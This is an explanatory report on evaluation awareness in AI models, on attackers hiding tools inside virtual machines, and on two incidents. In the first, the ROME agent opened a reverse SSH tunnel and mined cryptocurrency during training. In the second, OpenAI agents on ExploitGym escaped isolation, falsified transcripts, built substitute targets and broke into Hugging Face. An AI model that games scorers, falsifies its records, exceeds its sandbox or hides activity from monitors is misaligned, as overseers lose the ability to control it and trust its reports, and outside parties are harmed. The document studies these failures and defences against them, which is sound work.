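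Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Nolan's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often showed it. The evaluation-awareness figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) vary widely with the kind of test.

The lowest figure for Astra comes from a simulation of ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. It removed the final turn of each conversation, had the model being tested write a new one, and used another model to simulate the tools' replies. Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models.

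Because of that mixture of models, OpenAI prefers another measure of realism. It showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. This is reassuring for the older model, but Astra mentioned testing more than three times as often and may be better at spotting the difference.

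Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found much higher rates of test awareness in six environments designed to reveal deception and sabotage. At a very high reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour did "not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short time Apollo had for testing.

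These rates include only awareness that a model expresses in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Astra tends to write less reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the news outlet Transformer suggested that its true rate of awareness may be higher. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put such awareness into words. Researchers can also look for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that this method found signs that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

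### Where the analogy with malware breaks down

Developers design evasive malware to recognise a sandbox and hide its purpose there. But a model can recognise a test without being designed to, and may then carry on as before. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task. It considers metagaming harmless in itself, but a prerequisite for getting around monitoring.

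OpenAI therefore counts separately the cases where a model seems to act on such reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Another model judges this by reading the chain of thought, which cannot establish what caused the behaviour. In the Codex simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, so Astra had 53% fewer. As a rough check, OpenAI also compared them only on tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra had about 57% fewer. Astra's better result therefore does not seem to depend on stated awareness of being tested, though unstated awareness could still have contributed.

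Comparing environments is also harder with a model, because its behaviour varies by chance between runs. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 2% of runs, whether or not it suspects a test. A batch of 100 runs would contain no forbidden action about 13% of the time, so an evaluator who saw none in one environment and two in another would have little reason to suspect evasion.

A model can behave worse in a test than it would in real work if it decides that nothing in the test is real. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other models simulated everything Astra could reach. Astra went outside the exercise and attacked simulated internet targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered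 that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation.

The institute does not yet know how far this influenced Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges the targets to be simulated, the result is weaker evidence of danger in the real world. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions. A model that makes this mistake may do real damage, unlike evasive malware, which does not attack a real computer that it mistakes for a sandbox.

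## Hidden virtual machines in real intrusions, 2020 to 2026

Some intruders bring a virtual machine into the network they are attacking and run their tools inside it, where the victim's security software cannot monitor them. Evasive malware, by contrast, avoids virtual machines because an analyst may be watching. The intruders' virtual machines are far simpler than the research hypervisors of 2006, which ran beneath the victim's operating system. They run on top of an ordinary host, like any other program, and do not need to pass for real computers.

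In most of these cases, the monitor is endpoint security software, which companies install on each computer to scan files, track running processes and block those that behave like malware. It can do little of this inside a virtual machine unless someone installs a copy there too.

### Ragnar Locker: 282 MB to hide 49 kB

Ragnar Locker is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so criminals can demand payment to restore them. The gang behind it broke into company networks and often stole data before encrypting files. In April 2020, the gang claimed to have taken 10 terabytes from the energy company Energias de Portugal and demanded 1,580 bitcoin, then worth about $11 million.

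The following month, the security company Sophos described a new tactic in Loman's *Ragnar Locker ransomware deploys virtual machine to dodge security*. Loman reported that the gang had installed a 2009 copy of the hypervisor VirtualBox and a stripped-down Windows XP guest on each targeted computer. The guest, whose virtual disk took up 282 MB, was there to conceal a 49 kB program.

A virtual machine normally protects the host from whatever runs in the guest. Stockley explains in *The ransomware that attacks you from inside a virtual machine* that the attackers reversed this, aiming to protect their guest from the security software on the host. Because they also controlled the host, they could give the guest access to the host's disks and network drives through VirtualBox's ordinary file-sharing feature. The ransomware could then encrypt the victim's real files without leaving the guest.

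Security software on the host could not observe the ransomware's process. It could observe the files changing, but it traced the changes to VirtualBox, a legitimate product. Sophos' *The realities of ransomware* reports that this was confusing because the encryption at first appeared to originate from the trusted VirtualBox process. The host's record was accurate, since VirtualBox did write the encrypted data to disk, but it didn't identify the program inside the guest that had produced the data. Containers that an agent starts through Docker raise a similar problem.

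The attack left many other traces on the host. Loman could reconstruct the installation from the logs of Sophos' own product. Among other things, the attackers downloaded a large unsigned installer, tried to shut down the antivirus software, and deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps. They also had a list of 50 programs to close, mostly business software, so that they could encrypt the files those programs had open. A monitor could have raised an alarm at several of these actions without knowing that a virtual machine was involved.

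Loman does not explain what first drew attention to the attack. The ransom note would have revealed it, since it contained the victim's name. Ransomware only has to stay hidden until it has encrypted the files, so a virtual machine that delays detection by an hour may be enough.

MITRE added the technique to its catalogue the next month as "Run Virtual Instance". Its advice to block unapproved virtualisation software fits this case well, because the attackers had to bring their own hypervisor. But the block would work only if an intruder with administrator rights couldn't disable it, and this gang was already trying to switch off the victim's defences.

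### Maze copies the technique and fails

In July 2020, a second gang, the operators of the Maze ransomware, tried the same technique in an attack in which they demanded $15 million. Brandt and Mackenzie describe the attack in *Maze attackers adopt Ragnar Locker virtual machine technique*. The gang's first two attempts at encryption failed because Sophos' software caught the ransomware by intercepting the Windows functions it used to encrypt files. For the third attempt, the attackers put the ransomware in a virtual machine with its own copy of Windows.

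This attempt, against a single file server, failed too. Sophos (2020) says that its responders immediately recognised and blocked it. The same team had handled the Ragnar Locker attack, so they already knew what such an attack looked like from outside the guest. Peter Mackenzie, who managed the response, called the technique "noisy" because of its large footprint and processor use. The newer guest system made the footprint several times larger:

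| | Installer | Virtual disk | Ransomware inside | Disk size relative to ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ragnar Locker | 122 MB | 282 MB | 49 kB | about 5,800 times |
| Maze | 733 MB | 1.9 GB | 494 kB | about 3,800 times |

A guest this large is easy to spot for anyone who checks the disk for new files. But the Maze result comes from one server, and an experienced team was already working on the network after two failed attacks. A company without such a team might not have noticed the attack until its files were unreadable. Sophos recommended layered security software, staff training and human threat hunters, who search a network for signs of an intruder. It sells both the software and the threat hunting.

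Ransomware attackers kept using virtual machines after that failure. In 2021, Symantec's *Ransomware* reported evidence that a growing number were doing so, again to avoid triggering antivirus software during encryption.

MITRE's entry also lists LoudMiner, which mined cryptocurrency in a Linux guest. Mining is harder to hide than a short burst of encryption because it has to keep using the host's processor to earn money.

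### Machines missing from MITRE's console

In January 2024, intruders used the technique against MITRE, which had catalogued it. They broke into NERVE, an unclassified network that MITRE uses for research and prototyping, by exploiting two previously unknown flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a remote-access product. When MITRE (2024) disclosed the intrusion on 19 April, its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, said the same attacker had compromised more than 1,700 organisations.

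The aim appears to have been espionage. MITRE attributed the attack to a Chinese state adversary after investigating with the security company CrowdStrike and law enforcement. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Hack* reports that the details matched what Mandiant, another security company, describes as a China-linked espionage group.

The first evidence of the MITRE intrusion dates from 31 December 2023. The intruders began manipulating virtual machines on 5 January 2024 and took data out of the network on 19 January. From mid-February to mid-March they kept their access and tried and failed to reach other systems. According to SecurityWeek, MITRE discovered the intrusion only in April, at least ten weeks after they took the data.

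NERVE had servers running ESXi, a VMware hypervisor, and administrators manage such servers through a central console called vCenter. Virtual machines are normal there, so finding one is not in itself a sign of intrusion, unlike finding an unexpected copy of VirtualBox on a laptop.

*Infiltrating Defenses* (Crumpton and Clancy, 2024) explains why the console did not list the intruders' machines. The intruders had administrator access to the hypervisors and created machines directly on them, bypassing the console. The console lists only registered machines, and nobody had registered these. They were also missing from the hypervisor's web page and some of its command-line tools, which rely on the same records.

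Every entry on the console's list could therefore be correct, but an administrator who treated the list as complete had a false view of the servers. The hidden machines held malicious software that maintained the intruders' access, and they could communicate with both the internet and the network's administrative systems.

The machines did leave traces in the hypervisor, which had to keep track of them while running them. The intruders also logged in to hypervisors remotely. Crumpton and Clancy advise looking for such logins at unusual times, or for remote access switched on outside normal maintenance.

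MITRE said only that it detected "suspicious activity" on the network, without specifying whether the hidden machines caused it or which tool detected it. The case is therefore good evidence that a console can fail to show running virtual machines, but weak evidence about which alarms detect them. MITRE took the network offline and found no indication that the intruders had reached its main business network or its partners' systems.

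### Comparing two inventories

Crumpton and Clancy's main test for hidden machines compares two lists from each server. One shows the machines in the management records, and the other, taken directly from the hypervisor, shows the machines running now. An intruder can avoid registering a machine, but the machine still needs memory and processor time from the hypervisor to run.

For each machine, there are three possible results:

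| In the management records | Running on the hypervisor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An ordinary machine in use |
| Yes | No | An ordinary machine that is switched off |
| No | Yes | An unregistered machine, which needs investigation |

The defender wants to find every virtual machine that is running but not registered.

Comparing only the total number of machines can miss one that an intruder has added. Suppose the records list 50 machines, of which 42 are running and 8 are switched off. If an intruder starts one more, the hypervisor reports 43 running machines, which is still below 50 and so looks normal. Matching the two lists machine by machine would reveal the running machine that has no record.

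MITRE published a script that automates the comparison, and CrowdStrike wrote another that can check many servers remotely. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adopted the same test in *Detect Rogue Virtual Machines* (March 2025). The document also advises responders to preserve the machine, its memory and its files if a match fails, isolate it, and watch its network traffic. They should consider destroying it only after a thorough analysis.

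This order matters because the guest's contents, which were hidden during the attack, may be the best evidence of what the intruder did. CISA also warns that removing a legitimate machine may be disruptive. An administrator might have created an unregistered machine for a quick test, so a mismatch alone does not prove an intrusion.

The comparison also covers only the moment when someone runs it. At MITRE, the intruders destroyed one of their own machines on 5 January, so a comparison in April could not have found it. Nor does the comparison flag a machine that an intruder has registered in the normal way. According to MITRE's entry, attackers may also create machines through the console, and both lists would include those.

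Both lists also come from a server on which the intruder may have administrator rights. The test worked against the method used at MITRE because the intruders had bypassed the management records but left the hypervisor's own list intact. If someone altered the hypervisor itself, the second list would be no more reliable than the first. The hypervisor's list is one layer closer to the hardware than the console, but it is still not an outside sensor.

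Crumpton and Clancy consulted VMware's security team and recommended secure boot, which checks the integrity of a server's start-up process. They call it the most effective countermeasure to the technique that let these machines survive a restart. Secure boot alone would not reveal a machine that was already running, so it complements the comparison. More than two years later, in November 2026, Kaspersky's *ESXi ransomware* still described the hypervisor layer as difficult to monitor.

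### Curly COMrades: a small guest behind the host's address

The security company Bitdefender gave the name Curly COMrades to a group it believes supports Russian interests. *Curly COMrades* (Schipor and Zugec, Bitdefender, November 2025) describes how the group sought covert, long-term access to its victims' networks. The group needed its guest virtual machine to stay hidden for months, longer than a ransomware gang would need.

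The intruders switched on Hyper-V, which is built into Windows, on selected computers, so they did not have to bring their own hypervisor. They then imported a small Linux guest that used 256 MB of memory and 120 MB of disk, less than half the disk size of Ragnar Locker's guest and about a sixteenth that of Maze's. The guest contained two custom programs, one that gave the intruders remote control and another that carried their connections through the victim's network.

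Security software on the host could not scan these programs or follow their behaviour. An administrator who listed the virtual machines would have seen the guest, but the intruders had disguised it with a name that suggested an ordinary Windows feature for developers.

The guest's traffic passed through the host's network connection and carried the host's address, so the guest had no unfamiliar address of the kind MITRE's entry describes. A firewall log would have identified the right computer, but the traffic would have looked like that computer's normal activity. One of the programs also wrapped its traffic in ordinary web requests to a Georgian website that the intruders had taken over and used as a relay.

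Georgia's national computer emergency response team, a government body that handles cyberattacks, detected a sample of the group's software on a system it was monitoring. The sample was communicating with the compromised website that served as the relay, which Bitdefender was also tracking. The team contacted Bitdefender, seized the web server and examined it. The server was redirecting one victim's traffic to the intruders' infrastructure and leaving all other traffic unaffected.

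The intruders had also stopped the server from recording the commands they typed. But the relay needed the redirection rules, so those had to stay in place for as long as the intruders used it. Schipor and Zugec credit this joint work with mapping the traffic, but they do not say it first led anyone to the hidden virtual machines. Forensic work and incident response uncovered those after Bitdefender's first report on the group in August.

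Much else remained visible on the victims' computers. Windows had to run the commands that enabled Hyper-V and imported the guest, and the guest's files were on the host's disk. The group also kept bringing in other programs to relay traffic. An intruder with a hidden guest still has to act on other computers to spread to them, and the group did so by abusing the Windows login system from outside the guest, activity that Schipor and Zugec call "highly detectable".

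Bitdefender advises companies to inspect network traffic on the host, restrict the built-in Windows tools that intruders misuse, and watch for stolen or forged login credentials. It names its own products for these jobs. Inspecting network traffic is sound advice whichever product is used, because the traffic had to leave through the host. Bitdefender does not measure how often this would have caught this group, whose traffic was designed to look like web browsing.

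### Two QEMU campaigns

QEMU is a free emulator and virtualisation program that developers use to test software. *QEMU abused to evade detection and enable ransomware delivery* (Demboski, Sophos, April 2026) describes two campaigns in which intruders used it to hide their tools on victims' computers. Demboski calls activity inside a QEMU virtual machine "essentially invisible" to endpoint security software.

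In November 2025, Sophos first observed a financially motivated campaign that it considers very likely to be connected to the PayoutsKing ransomware. The intruders used a Linux virtual machine to keep covert access to the network, store their tools and steal passwords. They first got in through remote-access products that did not require multi-factor authentication, and in January 2026 through a flaw in help-desk software.

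The other campaign appeared in February 2026. The intruders exploited a known flaw in a Citrix remote-access product, then built their attack tools by hand inside the virtual machine and used them to map the network and steal credentials. Later activity differed between victims, so Sophos suggested that the original intruders had sold their access to others, who may have had different aims.

ThaiCERT's *Payouts King Ransomware Uses QEMU to Deploy Hidden VM* (2026), a summary from 20 April, presents both campaigns as part of a single ransomware operation, but Demboski connects only the first to PayoutsKing.

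In both campaigns the tools were hidden from software on the host, but QEMU ran as a process on the host. In the first, the intruders also copied the network's password database using ordinary Windows programs, and their virtual machine opened an encrypted connection to an outside machine. In the second, the intruders created an administrator account, installed remote-support software and loaded a driver with a known security flaw. Demboski does not explain what first alerted the victims or Sophos in either campaign.

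Based on these traces, Demboski recommends looking for unapproved QEMU installations, unexpected tasks running with full system privileges, disk images disguised as other file types, and unusual encrypted connections leaving the network. Defenders can do all of these checks from outside the virtual machine.

### A rise without a count

Demboski reports an "uptick" in cases where intruders used QEMU to avoid detection. Sophos compares two campaigns it had identified since late 2025 with three earlier reports, from the security company Mandiant in November 2020, Kaspersky in March 2024 and Sophos itself in May 2025. It does not give the number of incidents in any period.

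The claim is therefore a judgement by analysts who see many intrusions. It may well be right, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it. Calculating a rate would require the number of intrusions that Sophos investigated each year and the number that involved QEMU. Without both, a reader cannot tell an increase in attacks from an increase in customers or a better search for QEMU. Sophos had more reason to search for it after its own case in May 2025.

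According to the report, the group behind the first campaign switched from QEMU to other methods of remote access from February 2026, which also runs against a simple upward trend. Demboski doesn't say why the group switched.

NVISO's *The Detection & Response Chronicles* (June 2026) describes an intruder who entered through a business partner's account and then ran malicious software in a QEMU guest. Several details match Sophos' first campaign, including the name of the guest's disk image and the remote-control software inside it. The same group may have been responsible for both, so treating this case as further support for the claim could count one campaign twice.

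NVISO advises companies with no business need for QEMU to raise an alarm whenever it runs. It advises other companies to judge the context, such as where the program is stored, what started it and how it uses the network. NVISO's search rules exclude the phone emulators that app developers use, many of which contain QEMU.

### What the host still showed

In all these cases, the guest hid what ran inside it but little else. A guest needs files on a disk, a process or hypervisor to run it, memory and processor time. To be useful to an intruder, it must also exchange data with other machines or change something on them. Curly COMrades reduced the disk to 120 MB and Ragnar Locker encrypted files through a trusted program, but neither could avoid these requirements.

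The difficulty for defenders was interpreting the traces. Virtualisation software is legitimate, web requests from known computers are routine, and virtual machines are expected on servers that host them. Each trace became suspicious only when someone compared it with what should have been there, such as the list of registered machines or the company's approved software.

These reports also cover only intrusions that someone discovered, so they cannot show how often the technique succeeds. Intruders at MITRE began manipulating virtual machines in early January, and MITRE did not discover the intrusion until April, which suggests that traces can go unnoticed for months.

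These intruders had to break in and gain administrator rights before they could start a guest, and much of the evidence against them came from those steps, including stolen passwords, new accounts and attacks on the antivirus software. A coding agent, by contrast, may receive the necessary rights, and even the virtualisation software, as part of its job. A monitor could then still find the guest's files, process, traffic and effects, but not the signs of a break-in that would normally prompt a search.

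## The ROME agent: a hidden tunnel found by a cloud firewall

The ROME agent's developers had given it a machine to run code on as part of its training, so it did not have to break in anywhere. Its network traffic revealed what it was doing. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a 36-page technical report published on 31 December 2025 and revised on 4 January 2026, describes the incident in two paragraphs. Nearly everything publicly known about the incident comes from them.

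### Training in thousands of sandboxes

ROME is a language model for programming and other tasks that take many steps. A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba built it on Alibaba's Qwen3 model. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that ROME has 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training.

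Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. In each attempt, or episode, the agent chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the episode ends. The training system then scores the whole episode and uses many such scores to update the model, making high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The agent's code ran in sandboxes managed by a system called ROCK, which can run tens of thousands of them at once. Each task had its own sandbox, so that a crash or a damaged file would not affect other tasks on the same machine. ROCK also included a proxy that was supposed to control which outside addresses each sandbox could contact.

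Wang and colleagues report two main kinds of unauthorised behaviour. In the instance they call most striking, the agent opened and used a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an external address. SSH is a standard way to log in to another computer over an encrypted connection. Firewalls commonly block connections from outside but allow computers inside to connect out. With a reverse tunnel, the inside computer makes the outgoing connection, and someone at the other end can use it to reach back in. Administrators also use such tunnels for remote maintenance.

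The agent also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors (GPUs) that the team had set aside for its own work. Mining means doing large numbers of calculations for a chance to earn digital coins. The agent's mining took computing power away from training and raised the team's costs. Wang and colleagues do not say how much power it used, how long it lasted, or whether it earned anything.

Neither behaviour involved a hidden virtual machine. The tunnel's encryption concealed the traffic inside it, but not the connection itself. Mining is hard to notice on training servers because their GPUs are expected to be busy.

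### From firewall alerts to the agent's logs

The discovery went through five stages:

1. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. They included attempts to reach resources on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.
2. The team treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as badly configured controls on outgoing traffic or an outside intruder.
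3. The violations came back intermittently over several training runs, with no clear pattern in time.
4. The team compared the times of the alerts with its system telemetry and its records of training episodes. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.
5. In the model's logs for those episodes, the team found the agent starting the tool calls and code that led to the traffic.

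Wang and colleagues describe alerts about the internal network and mining, but they do not say whether the tunnel triggered its own alert, so the team may have found it in the logs after other traffic drew attention to the servers.

The training curves, which plot measures such as the agent's score over time, had given no warning. A score based on whether a program passes its tests would not fall because the agent was also mining. The other records each held part of the answer:

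| Record | What it could show alone | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall alerts | Which servers sent suspicious traffic, and when | Which program sent it, and who or what started that program |
| Training records | Which episodes were running, and when the agent used tools | What those tools sent over the network |
| Model logs | Which tool calls and code the agent started | What the code did once it was running |

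The firewall's alert times narrowed the search through the model logs. A person reading the logs could have noticed a suspicious command without the alerts, but the team trained ROME on more than a million recorded episodes, far too many to read without knowing where to look.

Logs of tool calls, like the transcript in the towns example, can omit what a command went on to do. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose compensating users when such logs prove that an agent broke a rule, but they accept that their system can check only what the logs expose. If a script opens a connection, an outside sensor such as the firewall provides better evidence of it than the logs do.

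### How strong was the match?

Alerts that coincide with agents' activity are good evidence that the agents caused them only if the match would be unlikely by chance. Suppose that agents on a server were running code 90% of the time, and that ten alerts arrived at random for unrelated reasons. The chance that all ten would coincide with an agent running code is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). If agents were running code only 10% of the time, the chance would be one in ten billion.

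Wang and colleagues do not publish the number of alerts or the share of time that agents spent running code, which could be high on busy training servers. Their evidence is stronger than the first calculation suggests, because the alerts coincided with particular episodes and the logs of those episodes contained actions that led to the traffic. But the team did not publish the logs, so readers cannot check what actions they contained.

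The match makes an intruder working independently of the training runs unlikely, but it does not rule out a failure in the team's own network controls. Wang and colleagues write that the agent "established and used" the tunnel, so the connection must have got past any restrictions in place. Perhaps the sandbox's rules allowed it, or the agent found a way around them. Wang and colleagues say only that the agent violated the "assumed execution boundary". In *sfv's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, sfv similarly concluded that either the sandbox was very poorly made or the model was fairly clever.

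### Which model did it?

Press reports identified the agent as ROME, but the paper's two paragraphs about the incident refer only to "the agent". A commenter on the LessWrong post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons* noticed that these paragraphs appear in the part of the paper about preparing training data. Some of that data came from stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude and a much larger Qwen model, which worked through tasks for ROME to learn from. The commenter suggested that one of these models might have been responsible.

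Most of the paper's wording suggests that the agent was ROME or an earlier version of it. Wang and colleagues matched the alerts to records of reinforcement learning and attribute the behaviour to this kind of training, which they applied to ROME. Which model it was affects the explanation, because a teacher model that the team was not training could not have learned the behaviour from the team's training.

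### A way to gain resources

The LessWrong post argues that the agent concluded that money would help it complete its task and set out to get some. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) links the case to "convergent instrumental goals", which are intermediate aims, such as acquiring money or computing power, that help with almost any final goal. Safety researchers have long expected capable AI systems to pursue them.

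The behaviour broadly fits this theory, since mining can produce money and a tunnel can provide access. Wang and colleagues also call the events "instrumental side effects" of the agent's use of tools. The phrase is ambiguous because an instrumental action is chosen as a means to something else, while a side effect is unintended. Several commenters objected that the paper does not mention the motive given in the post.

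To support the theory, the team would need to show what the agent expected to gain. Evidence could include the agent's written reasoning before it started mining, or signs that it had somewhere to receive the coins and a use for them. The account of the incident includes none of this evidence. According to the account, the task did not require the behaviour. This makes it less likely that the agent planned to finish the task by earning money, though it could have misjudged what the task required.

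### A by-product of training

Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning, not a conscious decision. This explanation is closer to what Wang and colleagues say, and it has a plausible mechanism. An agent tries many actions during training, and if an episode succeeds, the high score can also reinforce actions that contributed nothing to the success. An agent that once started a miner and then passed its tests might become slightly more likely to start one again.

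This could explain why the behaviour recurred without instruction, but not where the idea of mining came from. Live Science suggests that ROME's training data may have included material about mining, but calls the trigger unclear.

If training reinforced the behaviour, it should have become more common as training went on, or at least after episodes in which it accompanied a high score. Wang and colleagues could have checked for such a trend, but they report none. They say the violations had no clear pattern in time, which is slight evidence against a steady increase, although it may only mean that the alerts came at irregular hours. They also do not compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, which would be the most direct test.

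### A security incident with a missing step

Someone replying to sfv's post offered a more ordinary explanation: the agent might have installed a malicious software package, which then opened the tunnel. The commenter pointed out that a reverse tunnel is almost useless to an agent already running inside Alibaba Cloud, but very useful to an outside attacker who wants to look around and mine cryptocurrency.

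The theory that an installed package opened the tunnel fits some of the evidence. Coding agents often install packages, and installing one is a tool call, so the traffic would begin during an episode and the log would show the agent starting the action that led to it. The main evidence against this theory is the team's statement that the agent itself established and used the tunnel. The exact command would probably settle the matter, but Wang and colleagues do not quote it or identify the external address. If the agent wrote an instruction to open a tunnel to a particular address, the package theory fails, unless the agent was following instructions in something it had read. If the log contains only an installation, the package theory is the best one available.

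A related possibility is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a file or web page in the hope that an agent will read and obey them. heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reports that the team ruled this out, but Wang and colleagues wrote only that no prompt requesting tunnelling or mining had triggered the incident. They do not describe looking for hidden instructions in the files and packages the agent had used.

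### A later explanation: a simulated miner

The LessWrong discussion also quotes a follow-up on the social network X, which a commenter attributes to Alibaba. According to this account, the team had asked a model to do a security audit by investigating unusual processor use on a server. The model went beyond its instructions and decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner to "construct a suspicious process scenario".

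If this describes the same incident, the mining no longer looks like an attempt to make money. The idea would have come from the task, since hidden miners are a common cause of unexplained processor use. The account still fits the paper's statement that nobody asked for mining.

The follow-up leaves other things unexplained. The passage quoted on LessWrong doesn't mention the tunnel or the attempts to reach the internal network. A simulated miner would not need to take over GPUs or exchange data with a mining service, yet the paper reports real GPU use and traffic consistent with mining. Perhaps the agent ran real mining software as its simulation. The follow-up also concerns one task, while the alerts recurred over several runs.

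This version would be closer to a false view than the original. An agent asked to find the cause of a problem would have created a suspicious process itself. If it had then reported that process as the cause, the user would have received a false account of the server. The quoted passage does not cover what the agent reported.

### No evidence of an intention to deceive

The paper does not establish that the agent intended to deceive a monitor. Wang and colleagues warn that a reverse tunnel can weaken human supervision, but any such tunnel can do this, whatever the reason for opening it. They describe the mining as "quietly" diverting computing power, but give no evidence that the agent tried to conceal it. SSH encrypts every connection, so the encryption is not evidence of an attempt to hide either.

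If anything, the logs are evidence against concealment. They still contained the tool calls that let the team trace the traffic to the agent, and Wang and colleagues do not report that the agent deleted or changed any of them. The researchers later drew up a general classification of risks that lists "concealing side objectives or manipulating logs" among the kinds of deception an agent should avoid, but they give no count of how often each occurred.

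Press coverage adds little to the evidence because the reports repeat the same paper. When Axios covered the case in March 2026, more than two months after the paper appeared, neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to its questions. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents, is weak separate confirmation because it is labeled as AI-generated and its reasons for classifying the case discuss other events, including a lawsuit over a chatbot.

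Some readers also doubted the account after a text detector classified the passage as written by AI. Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about how reliable the detector was. Even if AI did write the passage, that would not show whether the events happened.

### Retraining the agent and restricting its network

The team responded mainly by changing the training data. It reviewed the logs of its whole dataset and sorted the problems into three groups: harmful actions, failures to stay within set limits, and behaviour that people could not trust or check. It then built a system that planted hazards in otherwise ordinary tasks, using misleading instructions, malicious files or tools with harmful side effects. In one example, a code-editing task nudges the agent towards changing protected system files as a short cut. The team paired these tasks with examples of safe behaviour for later training.

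Axios reports that the team also placed tighter restrictions on the model. The paper doesn't mention these restrictions in its account of the response, and it gives no figures for firewall alerts before and after the retraining. Retraining may make an agent less likely to open a tunnel, but it would do little against a malicious package, which does not depend on what the agent has learned.

Limiting a sandbox to approved network destinations would block a tunnel to any other address, whether the agent, a package or an intruder tried to open it. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek does this in its training sandboxes. Each task has a list of permitted destinations, and a filter in the kernel rejects all other traffic, whichever program sends it. ROCK also had network rules for each sandbox, so someone needs to check that such rules block what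 they should. DeepSeek's engineers say their controls address only part of the problem and are not a general defence against destructive behaviour, such as triggering faults in the kernel.

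## False transcripts and substitute targets in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The agent in the ROME case left its logs intact, which let its developers trace the suspicious traffic to it. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI tried to falsify their logs and built easier substitutes for the programs they had to attack. Either effort could have misled an automated scorer about what the agents had done if it had worked.

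The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives a target program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a flag, secret data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

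Most of the public evidence comes from two reports dated 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is by Wijk and colleagues, whom OpenAI had asked to examine the agents' behaviour. Two of them are from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one is from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### From the start of the test to the alarm

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after a security problem and starts launching tens of thousands of agents |
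| 8 | Agents reach the public internet and begin exchanging messages, although OpenAI intended to isolate them |
| 9 | Agents work on substitute targets and produce the first false tool records |
| 10 | Agents find working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
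| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alarm, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved |
| 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened. By then, about 1,200 agents had used the main improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

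### A check that did not exist

Some ExploitGym tasks have no legitimate solution. In one, the rest of the program discarded whatever the flaw produced, so nobody could have used the flaw to reach the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets may be impossible in this sense. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198.

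Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, solvable or not. But under their instructions, a flag counted only if they obtained it through the specified flaw. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag another way. Agents that had already seen their calculated flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to check where the flag first appeared in the transcript.

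An agent with an impossible task therefore had a reason to produce false evidence of success, and a poisoned agent also had a reason to remove evidence of what it had seen.

OpenAI had no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated. Some agents still cheated, but because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts, they avoided looking at their flag and worked to make the transcripts look legitimate.

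The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort. The outside investigators told Forlini that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's report describes them looking for solutions online. The investigators had used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications closely.

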